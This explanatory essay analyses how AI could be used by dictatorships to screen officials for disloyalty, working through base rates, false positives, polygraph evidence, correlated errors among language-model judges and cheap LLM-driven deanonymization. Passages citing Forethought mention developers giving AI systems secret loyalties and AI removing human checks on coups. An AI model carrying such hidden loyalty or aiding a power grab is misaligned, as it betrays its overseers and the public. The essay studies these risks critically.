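# Base rates, false positives and AI loyalty screening by regimes willing to purge

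## What is loyalty screening, and what could AI add to it?

Loyalty screening is the scoring or sorting of a regime's own officials, officers or party members by how likely they are to betray it. Betrayal here means acting against the regime from inside, by plotting against the ruler, spying, leaking, or refusing a decisive order such as one to fire on a crowd. Governments of every kind screen the people they trust with weapons and secrets, and democracies do it through security clearances. The stakes are higher in a dictatorship, where a ruler who overlooks a plotter may lose both power and life, and an officer who fails the screening may lose as much. A purge is a ruler's removal of many insiders at once, by dismissal, imprisonment or killing.

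### Why rulers depend on people they cannot read

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use military force, civil servants to run the administration and a broad workforce to sustain the economy, and keeps power only while enough of these people go along. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this point in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state.

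The same people are also a danger to the ruler. Forethought puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a conversation with the podcast host Filan, Davidson explained how coups work, drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers dread fighting one another and want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and the main public buildings and announce that the generals are with them. When nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers take it as true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most soldiers prefer the old ruler, as long as those soldiers don't know they are the majority. A ruler may therefore fall when only a few people turn, because the rest may follow without wanting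 to.

Finding those few is hard because fear leads everyone to act loyal. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Wintrobe (2012) observed that a dictator's power over people's conduct does not extend to their minds. The more he threatens his subjects, the less they tell him, and the less he knows about who is against him.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a small mathematical model. A ruler is popular with some probability p, which he and the opposition both know, though neither knows whether he is in fact popular. A popular ruler always gets applause. An unpopular one gets applause with probability q, and q rises with repression, because frightened people clap. After hearing applause, the chance that the ruler really is popular is

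p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always hears applause. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler would hear applause only 10% of the time, applause raises that chance to 87%. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler would hear it 90% of the time, applause raises the chance only to 43%, so he learns little from it. He then risks either sending out the security forces against a threat that doesn't exist, which Gehlbach and colleagues call an error of commission, or holding them back when the threat is real, which they call an error of omission. Their example of an error of omission is Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania, who stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 expecting cheers but was jeered, and died within four days.

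The model concerns a ruler's standing with the public, but the reasoning also applies to his staff, where his position is probably worse. In the model, the opposition knows as little as the ruler, whereas a colonel who is thinking of joining a plot knows his own intentions. Gehlbach and colleagues find that a partly competitive election can ease the ruler's problem with the public by releasing some information about discontent in a controlled way, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a general staff.

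### The older tools

Regimes have long relied on people to detect feigned loyalty. Informers report what their colleagues say when they think they are among friends. Denunciations come unsolicited and free of charge, but they mix real knowledge with grudges and ambition. Personnel files record the postings, relatives and foreign contacts a person has had over a career. Vetting interviewers question the person directly, sometimes using a polygraph, the so-called lie detector, which records bodily signs of stress.

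The political officer combines several of these tools in one post, and the Chinese army still relies on him. According to T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army assessment, every Chinese army unit from the company upwards has a political officer who shares command equally with the military commander. He manages the personnel files, and he and the unit's party committee approve promotions. He reports on the commander's loyalty to the political officer at the next level up, so the commander cannot block the report. T2COM also finds that this system can reduce fighting power, because the two men's need to agree can slow decisions, quarrels between them can weaken the unit, and political reliability can take priority over professional skill.

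A deeper weakness is that the people who screen for loyalty are insiders too. In July 2025 China's Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, issued new rules for its political officers, and the first section demands loyalty to the party's centre. The commission did not publish the full text, so Tang (2025), in *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*, pieced together the main points from 18 articles in the official press. Tang concluded that the main complaint was less about money than about improper personal ties (favours, patronage and promotions for friends). The rules came amid a purge that had already reached top leaders in charge of political work, including He Weidong and Miao Hua. Tang infers that Xi Jinping, China's leader, lost trust in them because of how they had handled personnel. That inference rests on press commentary rather than an official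 account of the cases, but even if it is wrong, whoever decides which officers count as loyal can fill an army with their own friends.

### What AI could change

The first thing AI could add is coverage. Informers report only what they happen to hear, and files contain only what someone chose to record. A system built on language models could read every message, report and expense claim that an officer produces and compare them with everyone else's. Barez, Friend and colleagues write in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that AI surveillance differs from older kinds because it takes in data on an enormous scale, predicts behaviour, acts without waiting for a human decision, and reaches its results by steps that outsiders cannot inspect. They are writing about the surveillance of citizens, but a regime's own staff should be easier to cover, since they work on the regime's phones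 and computers and have usually signed away any claim to privacy.

Vetting has traditionally happened at fixed moments, on recruitment or before a promotion, so an officer who turns against the ruler between interviews goes unnoticed. AI can recalculate a loyalty score every night. Speed is already a selling point for AI in ordinary clearance work. In June 2026 the US agency that vets security clearance holders said that AI was cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). One of its officials described AI making many tiny decisions and then passing the result up to a human.

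For a ruler who distrusts the security service, perhaps the largest change AI could bring is that screening would need far fewer people. Reading the correspondence of 100,000 officers once took an organisation big enough to form plots of its own. If software does the reading, a small office can run it. The ruler then has fewer screeners to worry about, but still has to rely on whoever builds the system, maintains it and decides what counts as suspicious. Forethought warns that developers could give an AI system a secret loyalty to themselves, and a screening system would be an attractive place to put one.

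It is much less certain what a machine can infer about a person than what it can read, and there is little public evidence. In July 2022, Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party* reported on equipment from a science centre in Hefei, in eastern China, that combined facial expressions, brain-wave readings and skin conductivity. In its own summary, the centre made a narrower claim than the headline, saying the device would measure how well party members concentrated on political education and absorbed it, and how far they felt grateful to the party and followed its lead. The summary gave no error rate, and the centre's post about the device soon disappeared.

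The American record is also unclear. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) reports that declassified slides and earlier official statements showed the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When her outlet asked about scientists' and lawyers' objections, the clearance agency replied that its current polygraph research uses no large language models and does not analyze voices or fleeting facial expressions. It did not address other models that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find deceptive patterns in speech and writing. Sternstein also reports critics' view that inferring people's thoughts from such signals lacks scientific backing and would compound errors.

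### Three meanings of "disloyal"

Part of the trouble is that the word covers different things, and a system that detects one of them may be useless for another.

An officer may be plotting or spying now. This conduct leaves traces, such as meetings, payments, copied files or a second telephone, and an investigator can in principle establish afterwards whether it took place. Very few officers are plotting or spying at any given time.

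An officer may be willing to join a plot but show no trace of it, and may not even know it, because nobody has asked yet. In Singh's account of coups, the officer's decision depends heavily on what the officer expects everyone else to do, so it can change within days. Incentives matter too. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model in which the threat to the ruler comes from his own right-hand man, who stays loyal as long as his share of the spoils makes a coup not worth trying. Some rulers in that position do without a deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, and others pick one who is neither too incompetent nor too competent, as Stalin did with Molotov. If these accounts are right, willingness to defect depends on the situation at least as much as on the person, and a score assigned to the person will miss much of it.

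Disloyalty can also mean privately disliking the ruler, which in an unpopular regime could describe most of the staff. This meaning is closest to what the Hefei device was supposed to detect. But dislike is a poor predictor of what an officer will do. Davidson told Filan that soldiers may hate a regime and still arrest anyone who moves against it, because they expect their comrades to do the same.

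A ruler who fears plots but screens for dislike will flag many people who would never have plotted against him. He may also clear a general who is contented but ambitious enough to attempt a coup.

### The four outcomes of a test

However the ruler defines disloyalty, a screening system can correctly flag a disloyal officer or clear a loyal one, and it can wrongly flag a loyal officer or clear a disloyal one. Suppose it examines 1,000 officers, of whom 100 are disloyal by that definition. These figures are invented to make the counting easy, and 100 is far more than the number of active plotters one would expect.

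| | The system flags them | The system passes them |
|---|---|---|
| **100 disloyal officers** | 80 caught | 20 missed (false negatives) |
| **900 loyal officers** | 90 wrongly accused (false positives) | 810 rightly cleared |

The base rate is the share of the group that is actually disloyal, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. A false positive is a loyal person whom the system flags as disloyal, and a false negative is a disloyal person whom it passes as loyal. The detection rate is the share of disloyal people whom the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of loyal people whom it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. These two rates are measured on different groups, which is easy to forget when someone calls a system "90% accurate".

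Most systems produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a cutoff above which the system flags a person. With a lower cutoff, the same system might catch 95 of the 100 disloyal officers but wrongly flag 270 of the 900 loyal ones. A higher cutoff would flag fewer loyal officers but miss more disloyal ones. The right cutoff depends on which mistake the ruler minds more, so the software cannot determine it.

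The number of false positives also depends on what the ruler means by "disloyal". If screening flags an officer who hates the ruler but would never act against him, the result is a false positive if the ruler is looking for plotters, but correct if he is looking for anyone who dislikes him.

### Human cooperation as a check on power

AI-safety researchers came to the subject by considering how rulers depend on other people. Forethought argues that this dependence has protected everyone else. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist, and anyone planning a power grab has to take that into account. Davidson told Filan that would-be autocrats need a respectable ideology for their supporters to rally behind, which keeps them from grabbing power too openly. Davidson's other example was Ghana, where a military regime handed power back to a more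 democratic government after discontent had spread through much of society.

Forethought fears that AI could remove this check by replacing the people. An army of machines that obeyed only the head of state would have no reluctant soldiers. Loyalty screening could weaken the same check by keeping the people but helping the ruler choose which ones. Screening is also technically easier, because language models of a kind that already exists can read an army's mail, whereas replacing the army would take large numbers of autonomous weapons and robots. And a plot has to begin with one officer cautiously sounding out another, which becomes more dangerous for both if a machine may be monitoring the conversation.

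Officers' refusal to carry out orders was never a complete check on rulers. Those who ordered the mass killings of the twentieth century found plenty of people to carry them out, and a ruler with a frightened army could do a great deal without computers. Still, if screening worked well enough to remove the officers who would have refused, it would weaken a check that has limited rulers for a very long time. That would make it a candidate for a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a developer or government commits to applying safeguards or limits on use.

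Some writers argue that false positives limit what AI can do for a dictator, because a system that accuses so many loyal people is of little use in finding the few who are disloyal. That reasoning is natural for anyone who sees a wrongful accusation as a failure, but it may not hold for a ruler who is willing to punish the innocent to get rid of the guilty.

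## Why does an accurate test for a rare trait flag mostly innocent people?

In the example of 1,000 officers, the system flagged 170, of whom 80 were disloyal. The share of flagged people who are disloyal is the test's predictive value. Here it was 47%, so a flagged officer was about as likely to be innocent as guilty.

In the earlier example, one officer in ten was disloyal. Suppose the ruler runs the same system, with the same 80% detection rate and 10% false positive rate, on an army of 100,000 officers where only one in a thousand is disloyal. The army then has 100 disloyal officers and 99,900 loyal ones. The system flags 80 of the disloyal officers and 9,990 of the loyal ones. Of the 10,070 officers flagged, fewer than one in a hundred is disloyal.

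The software works as well as before, but there are now 999 loyal officers for every disloyal one. Even with a high detection rate and a modest error rate among the loyal, it flags far more loyal officers than disloyal ones.

### Bayes' theorem

The same counting works for an army of any size. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. An officer picked at random has a probability d × b of being disloyal and flagged, and a probability f × (1 − b) of being loyal and flagged. Everyone on the list belongs to one of those two groups, so

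predictive value = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. It also gives the formula for what a dictator learns from applause.

The theorem is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. In this form,

odds of disloyalty after a flag = odds before the flag × (d / f).

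The likelihood ratio, d / f, is how many times likelier a flag is for a disloyal person than for a loyal one. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, so a flag multiplies the odds of disloyalty by 8. In the first army, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%, which matches the result found by counting. In the second, they rise from 1:999 to 8:999, a probability of 0.8%.

The odds form also shows that a flagged officer is more likely guilty than innocent only if the test's likelihood ratio is greater than the odds against guilt, which are 999 to 1 in the second army. To meet that standard, even a system that caught every plotter could wrongly flag no more than about one loyal officer in a thousand.

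A test can reliably identify a rare trait if its likelihood ratio is large enough to outweigh the low base rate. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the example of DNA profiles, where the chance of an accidental match is around one in a trillion. A match then makes guilt overwhelmingly likely, even for someone the police picked out of a database of a million people. Pollanen also describes the prosecutor's fallacy, in which someone hears that very few innocent people would match and concludes that a person who matches is very probably guilty. A ruler makes the same mistake if he learns that his system wrongly flags only 1% of loyal officers and infers that a flagged officer has a 99% chance of being a traitor.

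### The polygraph report

The best-known use of this arithmetic in personnel screening concerns the US Energy Department's polygraph tests. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that in 1998 American officials found intelligence suggesting that China had stolen secrets from the department's nuclear weapons laboratories. The department began screening staff in 1999, and Congress soon extended the programme to 13,000 employees, over the objections of many of the scientists. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to examine the evidence on the polygraph. A council committee led by the statistician Stephen Fienberg produced *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

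A polygraph examination yields a score, and liars tend to score higher than truthful people. The two groups overlap, however, because a truthful person who is afraid of the test may sweat as much as a liar. The committee used an accuracy index to measure how well the test separates the groups, regardless of where an examiner sets the cutoff. The index is the share of pairs, each made up of one liar and one truthful person, in which the liar scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5, and a test whose scores never overlapped would reach 1.0.

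Statisticians can also find the index by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff and measuring the area under the curve. Choosing a different cutoff selects a different point on the curve but doesn't change the index. An index of 0.90 therefore does not mean that the test gives the right answer for 90% of the people who take it.

The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, taking a polygraph test with an index of 0.90. It worked out the results for three cutoffs.

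| Cutoff | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Total flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 1,606 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 5 of 10 | 340 | 345 | 1.4% |
| High | 2 of 10 | 39 | 41 | 4.9% |

With the low cutoff, investigators would have to find 8 spies among 1,606 suspects. The high cutoff cuts the list to 41 people, but 8 of the 10 spies pass the test and go back to work. Raising the cutoff improves the predictive value, since the highest scores are more typical of liars. But it cannot reduce both kinds of error, because spies and loyal employees both appear at almost every score, and a cutoff that clears more loyal employees also clears more spies. Reducing both requires a test that separates the two groups better.

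A polygraph flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 5 at the low cutoff and by about 51 at the high cutoff. Both likelihood ratios are far below the 999 needed to make a flagged employee as likely to be a spy as not.

For comparison, the National Research Council applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. The low cutoff flagged 4,800 suspects, of whom 4,000 (83%) were guilty. At the high cutoff, 98% of those flagged were guilty. A police officer who has seen the polygraph work well in criminal cases could sincerely recommend it for screening, where few people are guilty, and be badly wrong.

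The percentage of correct results is misleading too. The test classifies 84% of the employees correctly at the low cutoff and 99.5% at the high one, where it misses most of the spies. A test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

Figures in an appendix to the National Academies' polygraph report show how much a better test would help. Suppose the cutoff is set to catch half the spies and 1 in 1,000 people tested is a spy. A poor test, with an accuracy index of 0.60, flags 545 innocent people for every spy it catches, while a test with an index of 0.90 flags 70. If 1 in 10 people tested is a spy, the poor test flags only about 5 innocent people per spy caught, far fewer than the better test does when everybody is screened.

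An index of 0.90 was also generous, because the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies and expected real screening to be less accurate. Laboratory volunteers usually lie about a staged crime and risk little if the examiner catches them. In screening, the questions are vague, the stakes are high, and a trained spy may have learned tricks to fool the machine.

Supporters of the polygraph dispute this pessimism. According to Cumming, the American Polygraph Association cites 80 research projects that put its accuracy between 80% and 98%, though most of them studied specific incidents rather than screening. But even if the test were right 98% of the time about both spies and loyal staff, with one spy per thousand employees, only about 5% of the people it flagged would be spies. The dispute over accuracy matters less than it appears to, because spies are so rare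 that most of the people flagged would be innocent at either side's figure.

### What the committee concluded

The committee found that the polygraph left the Energy Department with an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It judged the test too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on for employee screening. It said that if agencies used the test at all, a bad result should lead to an investigation and should never be enough by itself to dismiss someone. Doctors can use imperfect screening tests because they often have a more accurate test to follow up with, but the committee knew of none for the polygraph.

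*Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the National Academies' announcement of the findings, quoted Fienberg calling the polygraph a "blunt instrument" and warned that faith in the test could lead agencies to neglect other precautions. The National Research Council found that many security officials regarded an employee who passed as cleared of suspicion. In the committee's example, an employee's chance of being a spy is 1 in 1,000 before the test and 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245, after passing at the high cutoff, so a pass offers hardly any reassurance. The committee thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have passed three such tests without trying to cheat.

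The committee was more favourable about polygraph screening as a deterrent. It thought screening probably does discourage some spying and prompt some confessions, because people believe in it. Such belief can deter people even if the test doesn't work. In one experiment that the National Research Council describes, researchers gave students improper help with a classroom test and then asked them about it. Of 20 students attached to a fake lie detector, 13 admitted the help, compared with 1 of 20 asked without the machine. The committee also heard that the Soviet handlers of John Walker, a US Navy spy, had told him to avoid any job that required a polygraph test.

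The evidence is thinner than those stories suggest. The committee found no direct research on whether polygraph screening deters spies. Confessions are also unreliable. In another experiment, 17% of people confessed to a minor theft they had not committed after seeing a fake polygraph result implicating them. Still, the committee's reasoning is plausible, and worrying when applied to dictatorships. It expected deterrence to be strongest where people believe that the test works, that it may come at any time and that failing it will have severe consequences. A ruler who can punish as he likes can easily make the consequences severe, and software that scores officers every night would make testing a constant possibility.

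The Energy Department largely accepted the criticism. Cumming reports that in October 2006 it stopped using the polygraph to screen applicants and staff without a specific cause, but kept it for some purposes, including random counterintelligence checks. The intelligence agencies still considered polygraph screening useful.

### How rare is disloyalty?

The committee assumed 10 spies among 10,000 employees, and a different assumption would have given a very different table. To see the effect of the base rate alone, we can apply the same test to a staff of 100,000 and change only the share who are disloyal. This hypothetical test correctly classifies 99% of disloyal people and 99% of loyal ones, which is far better than any polygraph.

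| Base rate | A meaning of "disloyal" that might fit | Disloyal people flagged | Loyal people flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Spying for a foreign power | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Planning a coup in advance | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | Joining a coup attempt | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | Disliking the ruler | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of disloyal people on the list changes, while the number of loyal people stays almost the same.

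Real figures on spying are available, at least for the United States. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who were convicted of espionage or related offences, or against whom there was clear evidence. When they started, 138 of them held a security clearance. About 4.25 million people held clearances in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, so there was about one known offender from the whole period for every 31,000 people cleared that year.

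That comparison is rough because it sets nearly seventy years of offenders against the people who held clearances in a single year. Many more than 4.25 million people must have held one over those decades. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the cleared population in the last decade of the Cold War was at least as large as in 2010. The true rate of known offenders is therefore lower. But Herbig could count only cases that had come to light. If ten spies escaped detection for every one on the list, the rate would rise to about 1 in 2,800, and a flag from the 99% test would still be wrong about 97% of the time. The National Research Council reached a similar view from the history of the FBI, counting one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents.

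A coup needs more people. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the General Staff announced that 8,651 members of the armed forces had taken part. This was 1.5% of the 570,111 members reported by Bianet, a Turkish news site. The participants included 1,676 privates and 1,214 cadets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey’s coup attempt*. Some of these privates and cadets may have been following orders without knowing their purpose. Excluding both groups lowers the share to about 1%.

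Those figures come from a military leadership with an obvious interest in how large the plot appeared, and they count people who took part on the day. A ruler would want to find the plotters beforehand, when there were presumably fewer of them. Nobody has a reliable count of plotters at that stage, so the 1 in 1,000 in the table is a guess. Turkey's 1% also describes an army in the middle of a coup attempt. In most armies in most years, the number of people planning a coup may be zero, and then every officer a system flags as a plotter is innocent, however good the system is.

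Officials who privately dislike a dictator hide it, which is why the dictator wants to know who they are and why nobody can count them. The closest thing to a real figure for a common form of disloyalty concerns something much milder, minor breaches of security. Among the first 2,000 people to take the Energy Department's polygraph test, 85 gave suspicious readings and then admitted to such breaches, including "pillow talk" about their work. Officials told the National Research Council that nearly everyone who has held a clearance has committed at least one.

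Some of the department's officials took the 85 admissions as proof that the test was highly accurate. All 85 were correct results if the test was meant to find any breach, but false positives if it was meant to find spies, assuming none of the 85 was hiding something worse. The committee pointed out that examiners might well have got the same admissions from the employees who passed if they had questioned them in the same way. An interrogator looking for an offence that nearly everyone has committed will seldom accuse an innocent person, and a lie detector helps him little.

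### When most of the staff are disaffected

The problem is different for an unpopular ruler who wants to be rid of everyone who dislikes him. If half of his 100,000 staff do, the 99% test will flag 50,000 people, 49,500 of them correctly, for a predictive value of 99%. Error is then little reason to object to the test, but acting on the list would mean dismissing half the staff. Even at a base rate of 1 in 10, the test flags 10,800 people, about one in nine of those who run his ministries and command his troops.

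The ruler could decide to remove only those likely to act on their dislike of him. That shortens the list, but the trait he is looking for is rare again, so the false positives return. Dislike might still work as a first filter if plotters are more common among people who dislike him than among the rest.

The ruler also doesn't know which row of the table applies. The National Research Council notes that in screening nobody knows the true base rate, although rough limits may be possible. Suppose a frightened ruler believes that one officer in ten is plotting when the truth is one in a thousand. When the 99% test flags a colonel, the ruler will think the colonel is 92% likely to be guilty, but the real chance is 9%. A long list of flagged officers may then strengthen his belief that traitors surround him, though the test would have produced nearly as long a list if there had been none.

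### More data and more coincidences

Pollanen shows why a system with enough data may not always avoid this problem by requiring many separate warning signs before it flags anyone. One odd payment or one foreign telephone call doesn't prove that an officer is disloyal, and even fifteen such signs, which seem too many to be an accident, may not prove it.

Pollanen imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited, payments made and messages sent. Each attribute of an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern by coincidence. If investigators name fifteen attributes in advance, the chance that an innocent person matches on all fifteen is 0.005 to the fifteenth power, or about 3 in 10³⁵, which is effectively zero.

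Coincidental matches are much more likely when a system flags anyone who matches *any* fifteen attributes. There are about 7 × 10³² possible sets of fifteen among 1,000 attributes, and matching one set is enough. The average innocent person already matches five attributes (1,000 × 0.005), so fifteen is only three times the average. Pollanen calculates that about 0.023% of innocent people will match at least fifteen, which is 226 people in a city of a million.

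That result is less damaging than it sounds for a regime screening its own staff. Among 100,000 officers, the system would wrongly flag about 23. If 100 officers were plotting and the system caught 80 of them, nearly four-fifths of those flagged would be guilty. The figure of 80 is an assumption, because Pollanen calculates how often innocent people match but does not estimate how many signs real plotters would leave.

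The example also assumes that the attributes are independent, but in real life they cluster. An officer who spends a year at an embassy will have foreign contacts, foreign payments, foreign travel and gaps in his record at home, all for the same innocent reason. Such clusters do not change the average number of matches, but they make very high numbers more common. Pollanen roughly estimates that a year of daily observations contains only about six independent pieces of evidence if a person's habits persist for about a month at a time.

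Adding more data can suddenly produce many more false positives. If the system checks 2,000 attributes instead of 1,000 and still flags people at fifteen matches, the average innocent person now has ten matches, and about 8% of innocent people reach fifteen. Among 100,000 officers, the number wrongly flagged jumps from 23 to more than 8,000. Pollanen concludes that such systems have a limited life as data accumulate and that adjusting the cutoff cannot fix them. The second claim seems too strong, because under the same assumptions, raising the cutoff from fifteen matches to 24 would bring the false positive rate below its original level. Whether the system would still catch plotters depends on how many more signs of plotting the new data contained.

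Scoring people every night also creates more chances for error. If a system wrongly flagged 1% of loyal officers each night, and its mistakes were independent from night to night, it would flag 63% of them at least once in 100 nights. In practice the mistakes would probably not be independent, because the same harmless habits would keep triggering flags. Fewer loyal officers would then be flagged, but those who were would be flagged repeatedly.

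Which loyal officers are flagged depends partly on how closely the regime watches them. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and a system flags anyone who matches 3 of 100 attributes. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching by accident in the first neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the second, which the authorities watch more heavily. The system wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second, so quadrupling the chance of an accidental match produces about 23 times as many false positives. In an army, a military attaché who meets foreigners for a living would match many more suspicious patterns than a quartermaster who never leaves his base, even if both were equally loyal.

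## Can better AI or a second check remove the false positives?

False positives can look impossible to eliminate because plotters are so rare. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If the system were 99% accurate, it would catch most of the ten but also flag thousands of innocent people. They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events".

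Computing power cannot change Bayes' theorem or the number of threats, but a better system could be more accurate than the assumed 99%. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million instead of one in a hundred, its list would hold about ten real threats and one innocent person. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if its likelihood ratio exceeds about 100,000 in Anastasopoulos and Lian's population, or 999 in an army with one plotter per thousand officers. Whether any system can reach those figures depends on what evidence exists and how well the system uses it.

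Anastasopoulos and Lian have a stronger case when they argue that better AI only moves the trade-off between false positives and missed plotters. But the size of that shift matters, because having to accuse two innocent officers to catch one plotter presents a ruler with a very different choice from having to accuse two hundred.

They also concede that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the state already has a suspect, but they say that picking out strangers is a different kind of task. Under Bayes' theorem, the two tasks differ in degree, because a suspect starts with higher odds of guilt than a stranger. A first check can turn strangers into suspects, and a second check can then start from those higher odds.

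### Chaining two checks

The low cutoff in the polygraph example flagged 1,606 people, 8 of them spies, so the odds that a flagged person is a spy are about 1 to 200.

Suppose investigators now apply a second check that keeps 90% of the spies on the list and only 1% of the innocent people. About 7 spies and 16 innocent people remain. Nearly a third of the remaining suspects are guilty, a higher share than either check could have achieved alone. A third check of the same quality would leave six or seven spies and probably no innocent people. But each check also misses some spies, so about a third of the original ten would have escaped by then.

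The calculation multiplies the likelihood ratios:

odds after two flags = odds before × (d₁ / f₁) × (d₂ / f₂).

The polygraph's ratio of 5 and the second check's ratio of 90 multiply to 450. But d₂ and f₂ are the rates at which the second check flags disloyal and loyal people *whom the first check has already flagged*. If the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the first, f₂ may be much higher than the second check's false positive rate across the whole workforce. Suppose it flags 20% of the innocent people on the first check's list.

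| | Spies left | Innocent people left | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the polygraph | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| After a second check with independent errors | 7 | 16 | 31% |
| After a second check with overlapping errors | 7 | 320 | 2% |

A developer could truthfully report a 4% false positive rate for the overlapping check. If it were run on all 9,990 loyal employees, it would wrongly flag about 400, and 320 of those might be people who had already failed the polygraph. A ruler who multiplied the two published error rates would greatly overestimate how much he had learned from the second flag.

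Medicine relies on sequences of tests like this. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to expect that using the polygraph in sequence with other screening methods would catch more spies, but it found no serious investigation of the idea.

### Why errors overlap

A second check repeats the first one's mistakes when both rely on the same evidence. If one program flags a military attaché for the foreign contacts in his file, a different program that reads the same file will probably flag him too. Neither program can take into account an innocent explanation that the file leaves out.

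Using AI models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

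Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of that overlap is justified, because some applicants suit the job badly. Still, if one model rates an officer's file poorly, a second model's rating can't be treated as an independent check.

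Studies of language models that grade other models' work have found the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all fail on the same item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and found stronger dependence among the most accurate models. Even a differently built system may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge. These studies tested grading, not loyalty screening, but I see no reason to expect shared errors to be less of a danger to innocent officers.

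A second check is more independent of the first when it uses different evidence. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes a test on the CERT data, a widely used set of simulated company logs with insiders hidden in them. Combining several sources of evidence cut false positives from about 80 a day to 6. The combined system caught 81% of the insiders, and 58% of the people it flagged were insiders. Removing the email evidence hardly changed the result, which is a reason to doubt that reading an army's mail would be enough.

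### Cheap follow-up

The obvious way to get different evidence is to investigate each suspect. Investigators can trace a payment, compare a claimed journey with travel records or find out who owns a second telephone. With 1,606 suspects and a few dozen investigators, that work was the bottleneck. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider this bottleneck a permanent weakness of AI surveillance, because alerts pile up when humans have to verify them.

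AI may remove much of that bottleneck. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents summaries of 338 accounts on the discussion site Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed, and asked them to find the owners by searching the web. The agents correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and otherwise mostly declined to guess. Each search cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours. Searching for all 1,606 polygraph suspects would therefore cost less than $6,500.

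An inquiry into spying would be harder than this. The account owners had openly linked to their professional profiles before the researchers removed the links, so they had made little effort to hide. Each also had a real profile for the agent to find. Lermen and colleagues point out that if few of the people searched for had a match, most guesses would be wrong, which is the base-rate problem. But even if a proper inquiry cost a hundred times as much, a security service could afford one for every name on the list.

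How much the inquiry can settle depends on the offence. A search may find a payment from a foreign embassy, and few loyal officers will have received one they can't explain. If the ruler suspects an officer only of disliking him, there is no comparable evidence to find.

### What language models achieve now

Language models are bad at detecting lies, the task closest to what a polygraph does. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four models on 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and students' denials of cheating. About 41% were lies. Without extra reference material, the models caught 43.8% of the lies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the true statements, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2. If one person in a thousand were lying, a flag would raise the chance that the flagged person was lying from 0.10% to 0.12%.

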